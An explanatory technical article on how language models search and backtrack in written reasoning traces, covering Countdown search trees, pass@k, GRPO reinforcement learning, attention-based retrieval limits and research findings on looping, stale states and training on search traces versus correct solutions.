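# Backtracking in language models: how reinforcement learning changes it and where learned search fails

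## The basic ideas of search, backtracking and reinforcement learning

In computer science, search means solving a problem by trying sequences of choices until one of them reaches a goal. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point and choosing differently when a line of choices cannot succeed. Ordinary programs have long solved puzzles and scheduling problems this way. More recently, researchers have trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, to search in writing. The model writes out an attempt, writes that the attempt failed, and continues from an earlier step, in one continuous text. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them.

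### A puzzle and its search tree

Countdown is a number game that many of these studies use. The solver gets a few numbers and a target, combines two of the numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and replaces them with the result. The solver repeats this until one number is left, which must equal the target. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the solver must use every starting number exactly once.

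Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the small example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5 in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. A state is a position in the problem, here the numbers still available, so the starting state is {2, 3, 5}. Three pairs of numbers and four operations give twelve possible first moves. Excluding the three divisions, which produce fractions, leaves nine.

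| First move | Numbers left | Possible final results | Can it reach 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | 10, 0, 25, 1 | yes |
| 3 − 2 = 1 | 1, 5 | 6, 4, 5, 5 | no |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | 11, 1, 30 | no |
| 2 + 5 = 7 | 3, 7 | 10, 4, 21 | yes |
| 5 − 2 = 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 0, 9, 1 | no |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | 13, 7, 30 | no |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 2, 8 | 10, 6, 16, 4 | yes |
| 5 − 3 = 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0, 4, 1 | no |
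| 3 × 5 = 15 | 2, 15 | 17, 13, 30 | no |

The table shows the puzzle's whole search tree: the starting state at the root, nine branches below it, and 32 endings below those. Only three endings are solutions, and all three add all the starting numbers together. Six of the nine second-level states are dead ends, meaning that the solver can't reach a solution from them without undoing an earlier choice. The most tempting dead end is {3, 10}. It already contains the target, but the solver must still use the 3, and no operation on 3 and 10 gives 10.

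Depth-first search explores such a tree by following one branch all the way down before trying another. At each state it takes an untried move, and when none remain it goes back up one level and continues from there. On this puzzle, the search that Zhang and colleagues print starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves {3, 10}. It tries 3 + 10 = 13, returns to {3, 10}, and tries 10 − 3 = 7. It never tries 3 × 10, because the program that produced the search discards moves that look too far from the target. It then goes back to {2, 3, 5}. The earlier return from 13 to {3, 10} was also a backtrack, but it didn't help because the mistake was the first move, 2 × 5. From {2, 3, 5} the search tries 2 × 3 = 6, fails twice more, returns again, and solves the puzzle with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

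This puzzle is easy to solve at sight, but the tree grows quickly as numbers are added. Qin and colleagues count 1,152 possible paths with four starting numbers, and a fifth number multiplies that by forty. A solver therefore needs a way to choose which branches to try first. One simple heuristic, or rule of thumb, is to compare the sum of the remaining numbers with the target. By this measure {5, 6} is only 1 away from the target, even though it is a dead end.

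### Searching with a program and searching in text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier tokens when computing each new one. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A model that writes this way is called autoregressive. Each token depends on everything before it, and the model cannot change what it has already written.

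There are two ways to make such a model search. In the first, an outside program runs the search and stores the tree. It chooses which state to explore next and calls the language model only to suggest moves or rate states. Backtracking is easy because the program retrieves the earlier state unchanged from memory. In Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs, a program also runs the search from outside the network.

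In the second, the model itself writes the search in its trace, the text that precedes its answer. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, call this an "intrinsic" policy, as opposed to "extrinsic" methods that rely on a fixed outside procedure. They turned depth-first and breadth-first searches of Countdown puzzles into long strings of text and trained a model to continue such strings. The model has to copy out the current numbers, do the arithmetic, compare the result with the target and name the state to which it is returning, all of which the program did before. When it writes that it is going back to {2, 3, 5}, the failed branch stays in the text, and the return succeeds only if the next tokens continue from {2, 3, 5} rather than {3, 10}.

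A model can also use parallel sampling instead of backtracking. It makes several independent attempts at the same problem, and a checker selects a correct attempt, if there is one.

### Policies, values and repeated attempts

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible next steps. For a language model, a step is strictly a single token, and the probabilities depend on the text so far. In Countdown, though, it is often easier to think of a step as one arithmetic move.

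A value function estimates how likely a state is to lead to success. Because this depends on how the player moves from there, value is defined for a particular policy, as the average reward that policy goes on to earn from the state. For example, a player might choose uniformly at random among the legal moves and never backtrack, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. From {5, 5} this player has four moves, one of which reaches the target, so the value is 1/4. The value of {3, 7} is 1/3 and that of {2, 8} is 1/4. The six dead ends have value 0 under any policy that cannot backtrack. Averaging over the nine first moves gives the starting state a value of 5/54, or about 9%.

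That 9% is the player's success rate on a single attempt. The usual measure for several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The random player solves the puzzle within ten attempts about 62% of the time. A depth-first search that skips no moves always solves it. In the worst case, the search reaches 25 endings, first the 21 below the six dead ends and then four in a branch that holds a solution.

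For a real model, p is unknown. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore generated n = 200 attempts per problem and counted the number c that were correct. They then computed the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n would include a correct one as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Their model, OpenAI's early code-writing system Codex, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

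Pass@k should be calculated for each problem separately and then averaged. A model that always solves one problem and never solves another has an average success rate of 0.5, and its pass@10 over the two is also 0.5. Putting the average success rate into the formula would give 0.999. Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker. Someone with a hundred candidate programs and no tests to run on them can't reach that 70.2%, because they have no way to tell which programs are correct.

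### Learning from examples and learning from attempts

A newly pretrained language model has learned only to continue text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on this kind of training, gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The standard first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer supplies example texts, and each update raises the probability of every token in them. A Countdown example might be a puzzle followed by its solution or by an entire written search.

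Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use example texts. The model generates its own complete attempts, called rollouts, and an automatic check of the result determines the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, took reinforcement learning from human feedback and replaced its learned model of human preferences with a verification function. For Countdown, a few lines of code can check that the final expression uses each number once and equals the target. As Verma points out, flattery cannot influence a check like this, but the check may still test for the wrong thing.

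How does a single number at the end of a long text change the model? The basic rule is the policy gradient, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Williams (1992) and to Sutton and colleagues (2000). Write x for the problem, y for a rollout with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, r(x, y) for its reward, π for the policy, and J for the average reward that training tries to increase. Then

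∇J = E[ r(x, y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ].

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and E for an average over problems and rollouts from the current policy. Each term in the sum is the adjustment that would make one token more likely at its position. The rule adds these adjustments over the rollout and multiplies the total by the reward.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses one formula to describe both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the texts come from a fixed collection and the multiplier is always 1, while in reinforcement learning, the model generates the texts and the multiplier depends on how well each text scores.

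### GRPO, or scoring each attempt against the others

With rewards of 0 and 1, the plain rule multiplies failed rollouts by zero, so the model learns nothing directly from them. It also gives successes on easy and hard problems the same weight. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for rollouts that beat the baseline. It is negative for rollouts that fall short, which makes their tokens less likely. Older methods train a second network, called a value function, to estimate the baseline. This network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has to evaluate unfinished texts even though the only reward comes at the end.

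Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group supplies its own baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In GRPO, if two of four rollouts are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage on a harder problem, where fewer rollouts succeed. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed GRPO, used groups of sixteen to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If just one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, while each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability. The original version penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, though according to *On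 the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) many implementations leave this penalty out.

Two properties of GRPO matter for backtracking. The first is that the model learns nothing from a problem when every rollout in the group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. *RePO* (2025) observes that this happens most on problems that are much too easy or much too hard. Verma describes a first training run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet produce an acceptable attempt. Even on the small puzzle above, sixteen attempts by the random player would all fail about one time in five.

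The other property is that, when only the result is rewarded, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose a rollout tries 2 × 5, reaches 13 and 7, goes back to the start and finishes with 2 + 3 and 5 + 5. It is correct, so if it beats its group's average, the update makes all of it more likely, including the wasted first move. Another rollout plays 2 + 3, which is a good move, then 5 × 5 = 25, and stops. If it falls below the average, the update makes all of it less likely, including the good move. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. GRPO handles this only statistically. Over many rollouts, steps that appear more often in successes than in failures should become more likely.

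### What prepared examples leave out

If a model trains only on clean solutions, such as 2 + 3 = 5 followed by 5 + 5 = 10, its examples pass through {2, 3, 5} and {5, 5} but never {3, 10}. Nothing in the training directly shows it what to write from {3, 10}. The model can predict its examples almost perfectly and still have no usable way out of a dead end, so the problem appears only when it works alone and reaches {3, 10} by sampling 2 × 5, a step to which it gives some small probability.

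Gandhi and colleagues started from the concern that a model trained only on correct solutions may learn to treat every problem as something to solve in one clean pass. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified route-finding problem. They show that training on the shortest correct routes does not teach a model to back out of a bad branch efficiently, but rewarding its own attempts does. In experiments on finding a path through a hidden graph, *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) also reports that training on correct paths alone mostly taught the model what such paths look like, and that failed branches provided the signal for when to turn back.

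Prepared examples can include dead ends and backtracking, as those used by Gandhi and colleagues did. But those dead ends come from the program that wrote the examples, and the model will make mistakes of its own. In reinforcement learning, the current model generates the rollouts, so its training data includes the mistakes it now tends to make and what it does after them.

This raises the central question of why training on a model's own attempts can reveal search failures that training on prepared examples leaves hidden. The small tree illustrates part of the answer, since the model's attempts reach states the examples never visit. It also suggests that reaching those states may not be enough, because the reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeds. The reward doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong, and it is the same whether the model finds 10 by luck after a careless search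 or by searching well.

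## What backtracking requires of a model that cannot erase its text

When a model searches in writing, its failed branches stay in its input as it backtracks. For each part of backtracking that a program would handle with its memory, the model has to find the right earlier text.

### The steps of a written backtrack

Suppose a solver making 10 from 2, 3 and 5 has tried 2 × 5 and found that combining the result with 3 gives 13, 7 or 30, all of which miss the target. To backtrack, a program uses a stack of the states on the current branch, with the newest on top, and a visited list of the moves it has already tried, but a language model has only its trace as a record of both.

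| Step | What the program does | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the dead end | Finds no untried move at {3, 10} | Collect the failed results from the text, or work out in advance that {3, 10} cannot give 10 |
| Choose where to return | Removes {3, 10} from the stack, which leaves {2, 3, 5} on top | Judge which earlier choice was at fault |
| Reconstruct the state | Reads {2, 3, 5} from the stack | Find those three numbers among all the others and copy them |
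| Remember what it tried | Looks up 2 × 5 in the visited list | Find every move made from {2, 3, 5} and ignore moves made from other states |
| Choose a new branch | Takes a move that is not on the list | Give 2 × 5 a low probability, although the text already contains it |

The model retrieves earlier text through attention. For each new token, every layer computes a query, a list of numbers that acts as a search request, and compares it with a key computed for each earlier token. The closer the match, the more information from that earlier token enters the calculation. A program reads {2, 3, 5} from a known place in memory, whereas the model has to find it by matching queries to keys. The trace contains several 3s, so the query must also pick out the right one by its position or surroundings.

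Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, distinguish two ways of recognising a dead end. Reactive recognition happens once the contradiction is visible, as when 13, 7 and 30 have all appeared. Proactive recognition requires look-ahead, because the model must see that {3, 10} is a dead end before trying its moves. Their experiments mostly concern reactive recognition, and adding a learned detector for the proactive kind brought no benefit.

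A plain depth-first program doesn't have to choose where to return, because it always goes up one level. Some logic solvers trace a contradiction to the decision that caused it and jump straight back there. A language model can also return to any earlier step by naming it, but it has no separate procedure for finding the faulty one.

### Finding the state in the text

To measure how hard it is to remember what a search has tried, Phua and colleagues trained a transformer to judge whether a search had visited all k children of a tree's root. In an ordinary depth-first trace, these visits are scattered through the text. If the model retrieves each visit correctly with probability r, and the retrievals are independent, it retrieves all of them correctly with probability r^k. At r = 0.99, that is 91% for the nine first moves of the Countdown puzzle and 37% for a hundred branches. The measured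 accuracy roughly followed this curve, falling as k grew. The difficulty disappeared when the trace listed the visited children again at each decision.

Writing out the full current state did not solve everything, though. Whether to backtrack depends only on the state, so two searches that reach the same state by different routes should make the same decision. Phua and colleagues tested this on 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds. Across 28,420 pairs of identical states with different histories, the ordinary transformer preferred the same action in only about 71%. It had learned to base its decisions partly on the route because it was trained to imitate whole traces.

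The team then trained the same network with attention to earlier decisions blocked. When shown only the current state, this version solved 93% of the problems, while the ordinary version solved 5%. So the network could learn the task, but training it by imitation with full attention had not taught it to rely on the state. These models had about 6 million parameters, and an outside program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote down the state. A large language model has to do both jobs itself and has had far broader training, so these percentages don't apply to it.

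### Learning to search a graph

Choosing a good new branch takes some search inside the network before it writes anything. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers can learn to do this. The model received a graph with one-way links, a start point and a goal, and had to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. The researchers generated new problems without limit, so a lack of data could not explain a failure.

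How far ahead a model could look depended heavily on the mix of problems it was trained on. Simple random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A model trained on these was right 93% of the time on problems that required looking four steps ahead, but only 26% at five. Another model, trained equally on every distance up to 20, scored at least 96% at all of them, on graphs of up to 41 points. Saparov and colleagues traced this second model's internal calculations and found that it stored, for each point, a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next.

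This success did not extend to larger graphs. With network size fixed, fewer of the 14 training runs learned the task as the graphs grew, until almost none did. Larger networks, up to 60 million parameters, did not learn it more reliably. Depth-first traces made the task easier, in that three layers were enough, but the models still did worse as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better.

The obstacle seems to lie in training more than in what a transformer can represent. Earlier theoretical work cited by Saparov and colleagues shows that a transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any computer program. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied a related task that also became harder to learn with size, and found that small changes to how it was presented made a previously unlearnable version learnable. Saparov and colleagues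 acknowledge that much larger models might acquire the ability.

### How written searches fail in practice

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) looked for failures in full-size reasoning models. They chose eight tasks with known solution procedures and told six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to report their steps in a format that a program could check. All six models date from early 2025 or before.

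Incorrect backtracking means returning to the wrong state. One model had to list every distinct ordering of a row of 1s and a single 2, and it began with the 2 in last place. It should then have gone back a level or two and placed the 2 one position earlier. Instead, it planned to go back to the empty list and put the 2 first, which would give only two of the nine orderings it expected. It wrote that the others were missing, then proposed the same plan again.

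A skipped branch can follow from a miscount. One model had to find the largest value in each run of five consecutive numbers. It miscounted a list of 30 numbers as 29, concluded that there were 25 runs instead of 26, and never examined the last one. A model works from a stale state when it fails to account for changes its own moves have made. For example, in a task that merges the closest points into clusters, a model built new clusters from points it had already merged into others.

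Models revisited states and got stuck in endless loops in the 24 Game, a version of Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 more than once, and also in a different order, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model went back and forth between two unsuccessful lines 90 times and used up its token budget.

Later tests better show how common these failures are. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Gemini 3 got into loops in 66% of the inspected runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61%. In nearly all of these, the model noted in its trace that it had returned to a page, so it had found the record of its earlier visit but still failed to choose a different branch. Gemini 3 solved all the hard tasks in which it did not loop and 10% of those in which it did, though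 harder tasks also give a model more chances to loop.

Instructions do not reliably stop models from repeating moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, including GPT-5-Thinking, often repeated moves despite explicit instructions not to. The models still looped when given a list of valid moves. In *SokoBench* (2026), which uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, reasoning models repeated moves until they ran out of tokens, even in narrow corridors where a record of visited positions would be very short.

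The way the software picks tokens also affects how often a model repeatedly resumes from a point it has already rejected. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured this in failed attempts at the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 83% of failed attempts looped this way when the software always took the most likely token, and 48% did when it sampled. For a 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 52% and 38%.

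*EnvSimBench* (2026) found stale states in models' predictions of what an action does to a simulated environment. It tested seven leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched on. They predicted the resulting configuration correctly in 99–100% of cases where the action changed nothing, but in only 19–25% of cases where it changed something. A model that always copied the old state would score 100% on the first kind of case and 0% on the second.

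### Which failures cost correct answers

The most frequent failures are not always the most harmful. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into partly solved puzzles and had DeepSeek V3.2 continue from there. In Bridges, where the solver links numbered islands, starting on a wrong branch lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points, and a move that broke a rule lowered it by 10.6. Corrupting the written board had a borderline effect on Bridges but lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on Undead, a puzzle with mirrors in which the solver must track more. Inserting two failed detours, each followed by a return, had no measurable effect on accuracy in either puzzle. In the model's own failed traces, repeated reasoning occurred in 33% and rule-breaking moves in only 4%.

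*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from converting traces of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, into trees of states. Rederiving a result after moving on from it took about 1% of all tokens and was not associated with more wrong answers. When the model left a branch that could still succeed, it spent a median of 21% of its trace elsewhere before returning, but it was hardly more likely to end up wrong. When it took a step that the current state did not permit, the odds of a wrong answer were nearly three times as high as in traces of the same length on the same task.

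Li and colleagues observed correlations in one small model, while Maniparambil and colleagues directly changed the traces of one larger model on two puzzles. Both results suggest that revisiting a state mainly wastes tokens, and that losing track of the state or the rules causes more wrong answers. The exception is a loop that uses up the whole token budget.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on benchmarks that reward step-by-step calculation, models trained to reason at length recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models. But their recovery rate on one set of visual puzzles was only 23%, and the ordinary models recovered more often on a logic benchmark called LogiQA2.

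### How small omissions add up

Lu and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of skipped branches alone. Imagine a search tree with two branches at every choice and m solutions at depth d. To reach one particular solution, the solver must keep the right branch at every choice along the way, and it does so with probability q each time. If the omissions are independent, the probability of keeping the whole route is q multiplied by itself once per choice. Lu and colleagues count d − 1 choices, so the solver reaches this solution with probability q^(d−1) and misses it with probability 1 − q^(d−1). If the m routes are independent too, it misses all of them with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m. Therefore

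P(success) = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and one solution, this gives 0.63 at depth 10 and 0.23 at depth 30. With five solutions it gives 0.99 and 0.72. A benchmark of shallow problems with several solutions each would make such a solver look almost perfect. (Lu and colleagues describe a tree with d choices, not d − 1. Using d as the exponent changes the first figure only from 0.63 to 0.60.)

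The independence assumption is doubtful because solutions in the same part of a tree share their first choices. If all five solutions at depth 30 share their first 20 choices, the solver loses all of them by omitting any one of those branches, and its chance of success is at most 0.95^20, or 0.36, instead of 0.72. A real model also tends to skip branches that look unpromising rather than skipping at random, which helps if its judgement is good and hurts if the branch leading to a solution looks unpromising. It may also return to a branch it skipped, which the formula does not allow for.

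The formula also assumes that the solver can make more than d × 2^d moves, so it can fail only through omissions. At depth 30, that is 32 billion moves. A real model would run out of tokens long before that, so wasted effort could also make it fail.

### Failed attempts that stay in the context

A constant q would also be wrong if each mistake made later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no search. The model received a table of words and numbers, then one word per turn, and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate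 after a long, correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the errors increased.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of continuing the pattern in their context. The software also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn began with fresh reasoning. Because of that deletion, the experiment doesn't show what happens in one continuous trace where every failed branch remains.

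Thinking also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Addition is an easier test, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order. On tasks that require following a changing state, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured a limit of 31 steps for o3-mini, 29 for o3 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, with the two OpenAI models at medium effort.

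In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a model looking back at its own failed branches, with less encouraging results. They put one or two complete but wrong drafts in the prompt, told the model to check them, and asked for a new solution. On selected harder 24 Game problems, Qwen3-32B was right 78% of the time with no drafts, 43% with one and 25% with two. Its new expressions were also closer in structure to the wrong drafts than its attempts without drafts were. Labelling the drafts as wrong did not remove the effect. Stronger models lost much less. On 13 AIME 2025 problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%.

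Thinking models from the Qwen3 family were therefore unaffected in one experiment and badly affected in the other, probably because the tasks differed. Sinha and colleagues filled the history with wrong totals, which the models did not refer back to in their thinking. Cheng and colleagues gave the models drafts containing whole lines of reasoning about the same problem and instructed them to examine the drafts.

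*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces repeated mistakes in small models working as agents to the text of the failed action, not to the error message that follows. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in the context of seven open models. When the models then answered wrongly, they copied one of those answers more than 75% of the time.

A model that backtracks in writing has to write 2 × 5 before it can reject it, and having written it may make the model more likely to write it again. But the failed detours that Maniparambil and colleagues inserted did not lower DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy, perhaps because each one ended by returning to a correct state.

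### The cost of a long trace

Failed branches also cost computation. The first token requires one attention comparison, the second two, and so on, so a trace of n tokens requires

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons in each attention unit. A thousand tokens need about 500,000, and ten thousand need about 50 million. A program that leaves a branch can free the memory it used. In a standard transformer, every later token still incurs one comparison with every token of the abandoned branch.

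Attending to abandoned text adds little computation when a trace is short. If the network represents each token by w numbers, a standard layer does about 12w² multiplications per token regardless of the trace's length, and attention adds about 2nw when there are n tokens to compare. The two are equal at n = 6w, which is roughly 25,000 tokens for w = 4,096, a common width for models of about 8 billion parameters. A Countdown trace of a few thousand tokens is far below this, but hard puzzles can produce much longer traces. DeepSeek V3.2's failed traces in TopoBench averaged 35,000 tokens or more.

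The number of comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length, which also affects the choice between one long search and several short attempts. Ten separate attempts of 3,000 tokens need about 45 million comparisons, while a single trace of 30,000 tokens needs about 450 million. But in the single trace, the model can use what its failed branches revealed, which it cannot do across independent attempts.

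Some newer models use less computation by letting each token attend to only part of the earlier text, or by compressing that text into a fixed-size summary. A search can then fail because the model no longer has access to a line it needs to return to, such as the one containing {2, 3, 5}.

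## Training on written searches, and how they compare with repeated fresh attempts

A written search uses many more tokens than a solution alone. The alternative is to train a model only on correct solutions and let it start again when it fails. In 2024, one team found a weakness in this training method, while others trained models to write out searches. A 2025 study compared the two approaches with equal compute.

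### How training on correct solutions can go wrong

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle called the path-star task. Several separate paths lead out from a start point, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. For example, the start S might have two paths, S → A → B → C and S → D → E → F, with F as the goal. The prompt lists the links in random order. The only decision is at S, where the model must choose D over A, because each point after that has just one link to follow. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, since F can only be reached from E, E from D, and D from S.

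When a model trains on example texts, the software gives it the correct earlier tokens at every position, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. To predict E, the model only needs to look up the link out of D, because S and D are already in its input. It can predict F the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan name this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

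Once the model has learned the shortcut, training on the path's later points no longer helps it learn to work backwards. Only the first choice still helps, and it is hard to learn from because the model must combine several lookups correctly to get it right. If each of l steps could use any of c operations, there are c^l combinations. In the simplified case that Bachmann and Nagarajan analyse, only one combination works, and one wrong step means the model gets no credit for the correct ones.

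The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which does not use attention, on 200,000 graphs of one shape at a time. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d paths, they found the right path about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing. When given a randomly chosen first point, they nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there. Training on paths written backwards from the goal removed the difficulty, even for models trained from scratch. Replacing the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

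The path-star failure differs from an accumulation of small errors. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan, which a program that checks its steps and backtracks could recover. In the path-star task the model never learned the plan, so Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no such program could extract one. Trial and error would still solve this puzzle. With five paths, a solver that follows one to its end and goes back to try another if it reaches the wrong point needs at most five tries. Ten independent guesses would include the right path 89% of the time.

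Frydenlund disputes that this failure on the path-star task shows a general inability to plan. In Frydenlund's experiments, small changes made the task learnable even with teacher forcing. One change mixed paths of different lengths in training, and another used a random point along the path as the goal. Both leave the shortcut available but also give the model easier versions of the same backward lookup to learn from. None of the changes kept working as the number or length of the paths grew. In one variant, the models picked the correct first point but still failed to write the path between it and the goal, which led Frydenlund to suggest that reconstructing the path is harder than choosing it.

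Later results suggest that the failure is unusually severe in this task. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at each position, though the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. With two paths, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, while predicting one extra token raised it to 100%. On a branching tree, where every step needs a decision and the shortcut does not work, ordinary training began to succeed. On Countdown, ordinary training reached 60.3% and predicting seven tokens reached 64.9%. The gain was much larger on 3-SAT, from 10.4% to 87.5%. So training on solutions alone can make a model fairly good at Countdown, but how well it works depends heavily on the problem.

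### Imitating a search program

A trainer can show the model how a program found solutions, instead of improving training on the solutions themselves. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this in *Beyond A\** (2024) with A-star, a standard method for finding shortest routes. A-star keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the length of the route there to an estimate of the remaining length, and it always explores the state with the lowest total next.

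The training text records each of these operations. In a maze, the line "create 0 1 c1 c2" adds the cell at position (0, 1) to the list, with one step taken so far and an estimated two to go. A "close" line marks when the program explores that cell. The text ends with the shortest route. A backtrack appears only as a jump from one branch to a cell on another, with no explicit instruction to go back.

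Lehnert and colleagues trained some small transformers from scratch on these traces and trained others on the routes alone. With 100,000 or fewer training mazes, the models trained on traces did much better. In more than 90% of the test mazes, they reproduced a trace thousands of tokens long without a wrong token. With more data, the models trained on routes alone only partly caught up, and they got worse faster as the mazes grew.

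Training on traces had a smaller advantage on Sokoban, where the solver pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A model with 45 million parameters trained only on solutions found a shortest plan for 86.8% of 200 test puzzles, while a model of the same size trained on traces found one for 90.8%. A model with 757 million parameters trained only on solutions reached 92.2%.

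The researchers then trained the search model on its own shorter searches. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 32 traces, and the researchers kept the shortest trace that ended in a shortest plan, provided it was shorter than the original example. After three rounds, the model, now called Searchformer, found a shortest plan for 93.7% of the test puzzles. Its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A-star, the program it had first been trained to imitate.

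These experiments did not compare methods using equal amounts of computation. In one set of maze tests, each model made 64 attempts per maze, and a maze counted as solved if any attempt contained a shortest route. A search trace was at least ten times as long as a route alone, so the search models used far more computation per attempt.

### Streams of search in Countdown

A-star ranks the unexplored states and always takes the best one. Gandhi and colleagues wanted a model that could use many search methods and perhaps find its own. They wrote twelve search programs for Countdown, using depth-first and breadth-first search with different rules for ranking and discarding moves. Breadth-first search looks at all the moves from the current states before going a level deeper. The programs produced 500,000 searches on puzzles with four starting numbers, and 43% of the searches ended without a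 solution.

In one example, the target is 18 and the starting numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. The text first lists several possible moves and the numbers each would leave. It labels each resulting state, starting with "#0,0". When the search moves to a labelled state, the text repeats that state's numbers and the operations that led to it, which helps the model continue from the right place. The text doesn't include the scores that the programs used to rank moves, so the model has to infer why a search preferred one branch to another.

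A 250-million-parameter model trained from scratch on these searches solved 51.3% of new puzzles, while the same model trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved 25.7%. The search model did better even though it had seen only 285,000 solved puzzles and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. It did not closely follow any one of the twelve programs.

Gandhi and colleagues then improved the model in two ways. The first was to fine-tune it on its own successful attempts at the training puzzles, which added about 5 percentage points after three rounds. The second was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches, which added about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a set of training puzzles on which the programs' searches had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the twelve programs could solve. The 4% figure is stronger evidence that the models had gone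 beyond their examples, because another of the twelve programs might have solved many puzzles in the first set.

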